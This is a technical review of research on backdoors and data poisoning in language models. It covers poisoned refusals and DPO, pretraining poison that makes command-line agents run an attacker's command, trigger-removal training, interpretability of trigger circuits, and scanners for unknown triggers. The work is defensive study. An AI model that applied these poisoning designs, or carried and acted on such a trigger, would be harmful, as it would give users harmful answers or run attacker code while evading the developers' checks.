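Safety training on real preference data can also suppress a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of the refusals by adding a trigger sentence to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an ASR above 90%. Clean DPO then brought the ASR close to zero in every model, as did clean reinforcement learning with a reward model, a separate network that scores responses.

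The preference data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection by Anthropic in which people chose the less harmful of two replies. These pairs contain no trigger, but many of the rejected replies are examples of the target behaviour. This matters because of the way DPO calculates its loss. If z is the log-odds of a harmful reply over a safe one, and z₀ is its value when DPO begins, the loss for a pair that prefers the safe reply is

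L = −log σ(−β(z − z₀)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in z. The gradient with respect to z is β·σ(β(z − z₀)). At the start this equals β/2, or 0.1 with β = 0.2, no matter how rare harmful replies already are. Supervised fine-tuning on the same safe reply has a gradient equal to the probability of the harmful reply, which was about 0.0025 in the earlier example. DPO's initial gradient is therefore about 40 times as large.

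DPO can therefore keep lowering b long after a model has stopped giving harmful answers to ordinary requests. If b falls from −6 to −13, the log-odds with the trigger fall from 2.50 to −4.50 and the ASR falls from 92.4% to 1.1%. This calculation simplifies the model to two possible responses, and in a real model DPO may also change the features that detect the trigger.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it, because poisoning this second stage as well produces a strong attack. They report the following results for DPO with Qwen3-1.7B.

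| Poisoned share of refusals in fine-tuning | Poisoned share of DPO pairs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The two stages evidently reinforce each other, but this is weak evidence that a deactivated backdoor came back. Poisoned DPO data is nearly enough to produce the backdoor by itself. The poisoning percentages also refer to datasets of different sizes, so equal total percentages don't mean equal numbers of poisoned examples.

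In reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect when the earlier fine-tuning was clean, but in the larger models it preserved a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces. A model backdoored during fine-tuning already gives harmful answers to triggered requests, so the poisoned reward model can reinforce them, while a clean model rarely gives such answers. The poisoned reward model may therefore have kept the backdoor from fading rather than revived it.

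One experiment comes closer to testing whether the backdoor can be revived. Researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data for Llama, ran clean DPO, and then ran reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return. This is only weak evidence against the claim that clean DPO merely deactivates the backdoor, because reinforcement learning could hardly have rewarded a response that the model no longer gave. A better test would fine-tune the cleaned model and a never-poisoned model on poisoned examples, and compare how few each needs to give the backdoor response.

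### Backdoors that survived an agent's whole training

Hu and colleagues found that DPO on preference pairs from the same HH-RLHF collection made almost no difference. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The target behaviour was to output a fixed command that would run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

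They then turned each model into a command-line agent in three clean stages. For supervised fine-tuning, they made five passes over about 144,000 examples, of which nearly half were about terminal commands and a tenth were safe replies. They used 9,369 safety pairs for DPO and 200 terminal tasks with answers that a program could check for reinforcement learning. The table gives the mean over three training runs, and all columns but the last use Pass@32.

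| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Single-attempt ASR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
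| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The backdoor became more visible during clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model does not yet know the chat format used in their tests, so it could hold the association without acting on it. A test right after pretraining would have missed most of these backdoors. The low starting scores also make it impossible to tell how much of the original association the clean stages removed.

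For the rare string, the two measures show that success was concentrated in a few prompts. If the 4B model had a 1.8% chance on every prompt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44), but only 10.5% did. The trigger had no visible effect on roughly nine prompts in ten and worked about 17% of the time on the others, so something in the request itself must have helped.

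The prompts for the two triggers also involved different tasks, which may explain part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. Only the prompts for the ordinary string were requests to set up software, where a command that downloads and runs a script looks natural.

#### Stated rules and demonstrations

All the results in the table come from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system behaves. A second design used demonstrations, invented conversations in which the assistant responded to the trigger with the command. After all three clean stages, the 4B model poisoned with demonstrations had a Pass@32 of 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one.

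Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a stated rule teaches something closer to a fact, which those conversations never correct. This fits the wider pattern that clean data remove what they contradict. But the demonstrations scored no higher than 3.8% on average at any stage, so the experiment did not show a working backdoor disappearing. The models may never have applied the demonstrated pattern in the agent's chat format, which was deliberately left out of the demonstrations. The stated rules also appeared in more styles of document than the demonstrations did (50 versus 20).

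#### Model size and smaller amounts of poison

Larger models showed the behaviour more often with both triggers, although all three sizes had seen the same amount of clean and poisoned text. Training runs still differed widely at the end, with final Pass@32 for the ordinary string ranging from 0.5% to 30.6% at 0.6B. Hu and colleagues propose that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Larger models may instead learn the association more strongly in the first place, and the two explanations can't be distinguished without a meaningful score from before fine-tuning.

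The tests with less poison used one training run per setting. For the rare string at 4B, the final Pass@32 was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents) and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The last two figures correspond to 8 and 14 of 1,000 prompts, so the rise between them could easily be chance. The 20.0% came from the most successful of three runs at that rate, and the least successful reached only 3.8%, so the drop to about 1% could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

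Another single run shows that such comparisons are unreliable. A 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, while the three 1.7B models trained on a larger corpus with ten times as many poisoned documents averaged 4.0%. All five runs with 250 poisoned documents ended at 0%. This is consistent with the count of 250 for gibberish, because Souly and colleagues measured that before any post-training and with much longer poisoned documents.

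### Removing one trigger and suppressing others

A developer who knows the trigger can train against it by showing the model the trigger followed by normal text. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether this also weakens backdoors that the developer doesn't know about. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case.

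The researchers planted the backdoors during 50 steps of further pretraining, with each trigger in 1% of the texts in every batch. The Gaperon models already had language-switching backdoors from their original pretraining. To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained for 20 steps on data in which 1% of the texts contained its trigger and then continued in the same way as before the trigger. With batches of 1,024 texts, that is about 200 texts containing the trigger.

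In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the two backdoors that changed capitalisation. A control run of the same length on clean text without any trigger left all the backdoors intact, so general forgetting doesn't explain the effect, at least over 20 steps.

The method failed on backdoors triggered by fixed sentences, whose mean attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 100% after the researchers removed backdoors of the other kinds. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others, though one such removal barely changed the French one. The effect of removing one of the two fixed-sentence backdoors on the other also depended on which was removed.

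Bouger and colleagues propose that removal spreads between two backdoors when it requires similar changes inside the model. For each component, such as an attention head, they measure how far a removal shifts the component's output on texts with a given trigger, and take the average. If dᵢ and dⱼ are the lists of average shifts from two removals, the distance between them is

D = Σ |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|, summed over all components c

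Suppose one removal shifts three components by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, and another shifts them by 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. The distance between the two removals is 0.2. A third removal, with shifts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, is at a distance of 1.3 from the first. The researchers found that suppression can spread when the distance is small. The measure records only how far each component moved, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions would count as identical.

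A shared weight in the logistic model gives the same kind of spread. Suppose every backdoor depends partly on a common tendency to obey an odd phrase, with a weight of 5, and partly on its own trigger, with a weight of 3.5. With b at −6, each has log-odds of 2.5. Training against one trigger until its log-odds have fallen by 8 lowers the common weight and that trigger's own weight by 4 each. A second backdoor's log-odds then drop to −1.5, and its ASR falls from 92% to 18%. A third backdoor with a weight of 8 for its own trigger also drops by 4, from 7 to 3, but its ASR is still 95%.

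The fixed sentences could have survived because a sentence that never varies is easy to predict, so the model may have learned it more firmly than it learned to write in French or to sound cheerful. Bouger and colleagues suggest instead that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Comparing the log-probability of the sentence before and after each removal would help decide between these explanations, because it can reveal a weakening that the ASR does not show.

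The researchers propose that developers plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also suppressing any that an attacker has planted. They report that suppression can spread between backdoors from different training stages, which this defence would need. But its success would depend on how closely the developer's backdoors resemble the attacker's, which the developer cannot check for a backdoor nobody has found. A useful further test would be to run the removal training on odd phrases that nobody had planted. If that suppressed the attacker's backdoors equally well, developers would not need to plant their own.

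### How the clean data explain the conflict

The next table groups the experiments by what their clean data covered. Here, data that "discourage" the behaviour contain explicit rejections of it, or corrections where the model would otherwise be likely to show it.

| Later training | Contains the trigger | Discourages the behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, more pretraining for Pythia | No | No | Slow decline |
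| Souly and colleagues, harmless instructions for Llama | No | No | Near zero after 100,000 examples |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | No | No | Up to 100% ASR |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B agents | No | No | 92.7% and 10.5% Pass@32 |
| Bouger and colleagues, clean control | No | No | No effect in 20 steps |
| Souly and colleagues, German questions | No | Yes | Below 30%, or near zero |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | No | Yes | Near zero |
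| Bouger and colleagues, removal training | Yes | Yes | Suppressed, along with some other backdoors |

The most informative comparison is between the two DPO experiments, both of which used HH-RLHF pairs. In one, the target behaviour was a harmful answer, which the pairs repeatedly rejected, and the ASR collapsed. In the other, it was a terminal command, which the pairs did not cover, and Pass@32 changed by less than one percentage point at 4B. These results suggest that ordinary safety training protects least against behaviours that its data does not cover.

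But the two experiments differ in other ways. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoors in pretraining with about half a million documents, while Sanderson and colleagues used at most a few hundred examples in fine-tuning. The agents' DPO stage ran for only about 220 steps, at one-fortieth of the learning rate used in fine-tuning, so it may not have changed the models much at all. Llama lost its backdoor after 100,000 harmless examples, so the amount of clean training matters even when its content is unrelated.

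Model size may also matter. Souly and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* found backdoors persisting in larger models with hidden reasoning, whereas their own experiments and those of Zhang and colleagues used smaller models. A researcher could isolate the effect of the clean data's coverage by training four copies of one poisoned model for the same number of updates at the same learning rate. The first would train on unrelated text, the second on examples that reject the target behaviour, the third on unfamiliar phrases followed by normal replies, and the fourth on both kinds of corrective example.

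## Measurements inside the model when a trigger is present

A model's outputs show which strings set off a backdoor, but not how the model gets from the string to the response. To study that, researchers can record the model's internal activity or change parts of it. These two methods can give different results because some parts of a network react strongly to a trigger but have little effect on the output.

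### Attention between trigger and prompt

At each layer, a transformer updates the vector for every token by mixing in information from that token and earlier ones. Attention weights, which sum to one for each token, set how much information comes from each position.

Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger before the prompt in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the attention weights over all the attention heads (units that each calculate their own set of weights) in layers 12 to 19. The trigger tokens attended mainly to each other, and the prompt tokens attended little to them. A plot of attention weights normally fills one triangle, because a token cannot attend to later ones. This plot had a "double triangle", one for the trigger and one for the prompt, with a faint area between them that represents the prompt's weak attention to the trigger.

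That area was almost empty in the model trained to repeat one hostile sentence. Once this model has detected the trigger, the correct output is the same for every prompt, so combining the trigger with the prompt would not improve its predictions. The area was less empty in the model trained to write insecure code. This model has to combine the two somewhere, because the request determines which program to write and the trigger determines whether it should contain a flaw. The insecure-code trigger also differs in being a readable statement of the year, which a model might use even without a backdoor, and in working on about 92% of prompts in Llama, compared with 100% for the hostile sentence.

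Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger along a partly separate path. But the trigger changes the output, and attention is the only way for information to move between tokens, so some other position must attend to it. Averaging across heads can easily hide this attention. If one of the 256 heads in eight 32-head layers put all its weight on the trigger at the last prompt token, the average weight there would be only 0.4%.

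The published plots compare triggered prompts with clean ones. An irrelevant phrase of the same length as the trigger might also produce two triangles, even in an unpoisoned model. Testing such a phrase would show how much of the pattern comes from the backdoor.

### The fall in output entropy

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the trigger lowers the entropy of the output, the same measure of spread used in the search for glitch tokens. The table gives an invented example with four possible next tokens. Its last column shows exp(H), the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy H.

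| Prompt | Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| Trigger for insecure code | 60%, 25%, 10%, 5% | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Trigger for a fixed sentence | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.2 |

The measured differences follow the same order. The output became nearly deterministic with the fixed sentence. Randomness fell less with insecure code, which can take many forms.

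*ConfGuard* (2025) describes a similar sign called "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model gives very high probability to consecutive output tokens. Its detector counts how many tokens in a row are above a probability threshold and restarts the count when a token falls below it.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor depends on the length of the input, so there is no trigger string. The researchers mixed each input with random clean text and measured the entropy of the first output token. The entropy stayed close to the clean model's value for the shortest inputs and fell almost to zero for longer ones, where the backdoor worked more consistently. A weak backdoor may therefore barely change the entropy.

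Entropy describes the output, so it reveals little about how the model recognised the trigger. It also may not fall when a trigger is present. In Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, random tokens followed the trigger, and a model that has learned this well should spread its probability over many tokens. A question with one obvious answer produces low entropy even without a trigger, so Bullwinkel and colleagues measured entropy on open-ended prompts, where a fall would be visible.

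### Replacing part of the computation

Activation patching tests whether a component affects the response by replacing its activations with those from another run. Lelle first ran a clean adapter on 30 malicious prompts that contained the RFC trigger and saved the outputs of one type of component. He then ran the poisoned adapter on the same prompts, substituting the saved values in four neighbouring layers at a time. If the backdoor's response depends on that component, the poisoned adapter should go back to labelling the prompts as malicious.

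Without any substitution, the trigger worked on 22 of 30 prompts (73.3%). Lelle tested two parts of the feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. The gate projection helps control which of the block's internal units are active, and the down projection writes the block's result back into the token's vector. He also tested attention's value projection, which determines what information a token passes on when other tokens attend to it. The model has 28 layers, which gives 25 overlapping groups of four consecutive layers.

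| Component replaced | Lowest ASR | Layers with the lowest ASR | Mean ASR over all groups | Groups with ASR below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value projection (attention) | 46.7% | 20–23 | 60.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Gate projection (MLP) | 10.0% | 17–20 | 37.1% | 6 of 25 |
| Down projection (MLP) | 3.3% | 18–21 | 27.6% | 13 of 25 |

Replacing the down projection in layers 18–21 left only one success in 30 prompts. Lelle concludes that the value projection plays no causal part. This seems too strong, because replacing it in the most effective group of layers reduced successes from 22 to 14. Some of that drop could be chance, since there were only 30 prompts and 25 groups to choose from.

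These results do not contradict the attention pattern. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured attention weights, which depend on the query and key projections, and Lelle replaced neither. A model could use attention to detect the trigger and feed-forward layers to turn that signal into an answer.

Lelle's measurements show that a correlation can mislead about which part of the model most affects the response. He had earlier suspected the gate projection because the size of its weight updates differed most between clean and poisoned adapters, by 2.9% compared with 1.9% for the down projection. But patching showed that the down projection had the larger effect.

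Patching may not show where the model detects the trigger. The clean adapter's later feed-forward outputs probably encode its classification of the prompt as malicious, so copying them into the poisoned adapter could correct the label regardless of where detection happens. One could check this by making the same substitution on prompts that the poisoned adapter mislabels without the trigger. If that corrects them too, the effect is not specific to the backdoor. Lelle also compared only one clean adapter with one poisoned adapter.

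### From trigger to output in one model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a longer route in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer English-French model. A three-word, nine-token Latin phrase activates its pretraining backdoor, which makes the model continue English text in French.

The researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, which returned the output to English. They then restored one component at a time to its value from the undamaged run and measured the recovery:

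Recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_clean − D_corrupt) × 100%

D is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English tokens. If noise lowers D from 6 to −4, and restoring one component raises it to 2, the recovery is 6 of the 10 points lost, or 60%.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information from the trigger's tokens at its last position. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important together accounted for 20–25%. The last feed-forward block, which converts the signal into higher scores for French tokens, accounted for about 62%. A similar mechanism in the adapter models would be consistent with both Lelle's finding and Bullwinkel and colleagues' plots, since an early transfer of information would not appear in an average over layers 12 to 19. But those models learned their backdoors in fine-tuning,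 and nobody has traced the full mechanism in them.

Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from internal activations, to distinguish French from English. In layers 17 to 26, between those stages, the probes classified triggered text as English, yet damaging the activations at the trigger's last position in any layer removed the switch to French. The researchers propose that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the model's normal representation of French. But they found no stable direction for French in most of layers 17 to 26, so it is safer to conclude only that the probes missed a signal the output depended on.

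*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They calculated a direction u in the space of activations and scored each prompt by the dot product h · u, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. The score separated triggered prompts from others, even though the examples used to find u contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the two kinds of prompt produce such different activations that many directions would separate them.

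### Shared components and misleading detectors

A trigger can rely on parts of the network that also process ordinary text. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length in Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text. The two lists shared three to six heads. Measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, the overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43, while chance would give less than 0.01.

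*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in models backdoored to comply with harmful requests, the trigger moved the internal activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless requests. The backdoor may therefore only need to make later layers process the request as harmless, after which they produce an ordinary helpful reply.

If a backdoor shares components with normal behaviour, removing those components could damage both. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller targets in Gaperon with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list:

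x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Here hⱼ is the strength of feature j, dⱼ is its direction and b is a constant vector. The researchers scored each feature by how well its activity distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary training text. They then set the features for triggered prompts to zero to see whether the language switch stopped. They also added a feature to prompts without the trigger to see whether the switch began.

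Many features in the attention and feed-forward outputs detected the trigger well but had little effect when the researchers removed or added them. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, worked better. Even there, how well a feature detected the trigger was a poor guide to how well it controlled the response. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best detectors for the French and German triggers had the same F1 score of 0.946 (1 is perfect) when the autoencoders were trained on the standard data mixture. Adding a feature switched the response to French for up to 95% of English prompts, but to German for only up to 7%. Removing features cut the French response by up to 38 percentage points and the German one by up to 2. This comparison is approximate because the best scores for detection and control could come from different autoencoders. German may have been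 harder to produce because it made up less than 1% of the model's training data.

Lelle found feed-forward layers highly important, while Antoun and colleagues found that feed-forward features gave only weak control over the model. Lelle replaced the whole output of a projection in four layers, a much larger intervention than changing selected features, as Antoun and colleagues did.

### Memorised poison and imprecise triggers

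A backdoored model may also be able to reproduce its poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models with only the formatting marker that comes before a user's message, and each model generated one output under each of 510 sampling settings. They used a separate embedding model to match each of the 6,120 outputs to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the training examples matched most often all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched more distinct poisoned examples than clean ones.

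The fine-tuning data make it hard to tell how much of this is specific to poisoning. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned, and all of these contained the same trigger and the same sentence repeated many times. An output containing both the trigger and the repeated sentence would resemble many poisoned examples even if the model had invented the rest. Repetition alone might also explain the stronger memorization. A fair comparison would add an equally common harmless phrase and a fixed harmless reply to the clean examples.

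A model that has memorised a trigger may also respond to inputs that don't contain the exact trigger. Reproducing the trigger requires predicting each token from the ones before, whereas responding to it requires raising the probability of the target behaviour when certain tokens are in the input. For instance, a model that predicts each of the last four tokens of a five-token trigger with 95% probability completes the trigger correctly 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), but it might respond to any input that contains just one of those tokens.

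A model can memorise its trigger and still respond to parts of it. Gemma models that responded to single tokens of their trigger also reproduced the whole trigger in 72% of their outputs. Phi-4-mini, the least responsive to partial triggers of the three families tested, reproduced it in 54%. If memorisation made models respond only to the full trigger, one would expect the opposite order, although three families are too few to establish a relationship. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reproduced the trigger in 68% of outputs but the hostile sentence in only 0.5%, so a model can recall the trigger without recalling the response.

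### Does reasoning change the response?

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary neural networks with image classifiers built with DeepProbLog, in which a neural network recognises objects and a fixed logic program calculates the answer. The comparison covers four tasks, including arithmetic with pictures of digits, but no language models. Many current language models reason differently, by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give them a chance to notice that something is wrong.

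The logic program helped on average, but how much it helped depended on which answer the attacker chose. If the program adds a digit from a picture to a known 7, a trigger in the picture can change which digit the network recognises, but no digit gives a total of 3. A total of 12 is possible if the network recognises a 5, so the logic doesn't protect against that target. A language model's written reasoning doesn't strictly limit its final answer in this way.

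Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested written reasoning in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples in which certain mathematics problems served as triggers, making the reasoning switch to a different problem. With 280 poisoned examples, the switch appeared in 63.75% of the model's reasoning texts but affected only 14% of its final answers.

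Foerster and colleagues attribute the gap partly to self-correction, since the model often returned to a sound argument, and partly to a weak link between the written reasoning and the answer. Another explanation is that the researchers altered only the reasoning in the training data, not the final answers, so fine-tuning never taught the model to give a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning would stop a backdoor whose training examples also contain the attacker's answer.

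Bullwinkel and colleagues trained two reasoning models to output a hostile sentence when a trigger appears. The trigger produced the sentence on 100% of prompts in Phi-4-reasoning-plus and on 96.5–100% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The poisoned training responses contained only that sentence, so the models may have learned to skip the reasoning that could have corrected them. Researchers could test this directly by planting one backdoor in a model that can answer with or without written reasoning, then comparing its responses to the same triggered prompts in both modes.

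### Evidence for the three predictions

The measurements best fit a feature that responds to more than the exact string but still depends on the trigger's own words. In Gaperon-8B, five of the six orders of the three Latin words switched the language at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal did so 69.8% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the contribution of the early attention heads almost vanished. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads assemble each word separately and then add the results, so word order matters little. Word order also matters little in the three-word logistic model.

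The internal evidence for fallback is weaker. Scrambled tokens produced almost no response, as fallback predicts, but the researchers measured the signal for French and did not test whether the English continuation was sensible. The attention and entropy results help even less, because both could occur with either an exact match or a broad one. Changing a trigger one token at a time would be more informative, because it would show whether the internal signal disappears at once or fades gradually.

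Most of these models also had much stronger backdoors than an attacker could reliably plant through web pages. Gaperon is more realistic, because it learned its triggers during pretraining and its largest version has 24 billion parameters. But the three Gaperon analyses come from overlapping teams and cover only one kind of behaviour, switching languages, which the model could already do. Antoun and colleagues also tested Apertus, a model family whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. Their early tests found no reliable response to the trigger, so they had no working backdoor to examine.

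Experiments on small models with fixed triggers also can't show whether the same signs appear when the trigger is a category. With Hu and colleagues' file paths, for example, the trigger tokens may be scattered through a path that the model also needs for its normal work. The rest of the prompt would then probably attend to those tokens, and the double triangle might be faint or absent even though the backdoor works.

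## Searching for unknown triggers and testing on unusual inputs

A company that downloads a model usually cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor, let alone what the trigger is. Standard tests seldom help, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. Researchers have had more success with methods that exploit flaws in the backdoor, such as when the model has memorised the trigger or when many other strings also activate the backdoor.

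### Why ordinary tests miss a narrow trigger

After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models that Hu and colleagues turned into command-line agents averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Lelle's classifiers also kept a mean clean accuracy between 94.5% and 96.8% while the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of poisoned examples.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If n prompts produce no bad output, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad output on such prompts is below about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 prompts. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested, so if none of them contains the trigger, the test provides no information about what the trigger does.

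A tester could try random strings instead. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is one exact sequence of five. There are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ such sequences, so a random one matches with probability q = 10⁻²⁵. The chance of at least one match in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ 1 − exp(−Nq)

which reaches 50% when N is about 0.69/q. At a million strings per second, that would take more than 200 billion years.

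The odds are much higher if one particular token of the trigger is enough. A random five-token string contains that token with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)⁵, or about one in 20,000.

| What sets off the backdoor | Chance per random five-token string | Strings needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All five tokens in order | 10⁻²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Two particular tokens, adjacent and in order | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 billion |
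| One particular token | 0.005% | 14,000 |
| Any one of the five tokens | 0.025% | 2,800 |

If the trigger is a single token, the tester could try every vocabulary entry once instead of random strings. This takes 100,000 prompts and would have exposed the Gemma model that responded to a single vertical bar. These figures assume that the behaviour appears every time and that the tester recognises it. They also don't apply to a trigger such as a file path containing a company's name, which random tokens would almost never form but an employee of that company might type every day.

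### A scanner that starts from memorised text

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built, takes its candidate triggers from text the model has memorised, so it doesn't have to search every possible string. It needs the model's files, but no training data and no clean copy of the model.

The scanner first prompts the model with only a formatting marker, as in the memorisation experiment, and collects 510 texts. These often include poisoned examples.

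It then looks for fragments that recur in these texts, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. The program removes duplicates and standard text, groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer fragments and passes on those from the largest group.

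Next, it cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few open-ended prompts, and calculates a score:

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

A low score is suspicious. The first two terms capture the signs described in the previous section: weak attention from the prompt to the trigger, and low output entropy. (The entropy term also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.) The third term measures how improbable the model's usual reply has become:

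L_divergence = (1 / (S · ln V)) · Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model generates without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each one when the candidate is present, and V is the vocabulary size. If V is 100,000, this term is −0.06 for a candidate that leaves these tokens at a typical probability of 50%, and −0.60 for one that lowers them to 0.1%.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect a fixed-sentence backdoor, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and checks whether a candidate makes the replies much more alike, with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

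The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor (87.8%) and five of six with an insecure-code backdoor. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Other people had published two of the 41, and the scanner detected both.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor made its replies to different questions very similar. The clean-model results cover only the similarity test, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

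The scanner's task was easier because strings other than the exact trigger could also activate a backdoor. In two of the Llama-3.1-8B models, the best candidate had little in common with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it produced the hostile sentence every time. In one of the insecure-code models, the best candidate was a piece of program text that did not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but such a fragment might lead any model to write a type of program that is often insecure. Running it on the unpoisoned model would show whether it does.

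Of the five misses among the fixed-sentence models, three occurred because the search favoured pieces of the hostile sentence over the trigger, and two because the program lost the trigger when selecting fragments.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that they studied mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model further to respond only to the exact trigger string. They also assume that the model learned its backdoor in supervised fine-tuning. Half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which makes memorisation likely, but a model trained on a few hundred poisoned documents among billions may not reproduce any of them.

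The scanner is also not fully independent of the target behaviour. It can find candidate triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but the final test has to check for a particular kind of output. The similarity test could miss a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, because the model would give a different answer to each request. The researchers also weighted the score differently for their two behaviours.

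### Lists of test phrases

A simpler approach is to try a list of phrases and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Lelle placed each phrase p before malicious prompts and recorded rₚ, the share that the classifier labelled harmless. Two statistics summarise the results for a list of m phrases:

mean = (1/m) Σₚ rₚ

gap = max rₚ − mean

The gap between the highest success rate and the mean helps reveal a backdoor that few phrases trigger, while the mean helps reveal one that many phrases trigger. If one phrase in 20 works 60% of the time and the others never work, the mean is only 3%, but the gap is 57 percentage points. If ten of the 20 work 90% of the time and the others never work, the mean is 45% and the gap is 45 percentage points.

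Lelle tested four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones that all used the RFC citation as their trigger. The table shows how many poisoned adapters were detected when the threshold was set just high enough to pass all four clean ones.

| List of phrases | Detected by the gap | Detected by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 21 phrases, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The same list without the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
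| The same list without any RFC citation | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

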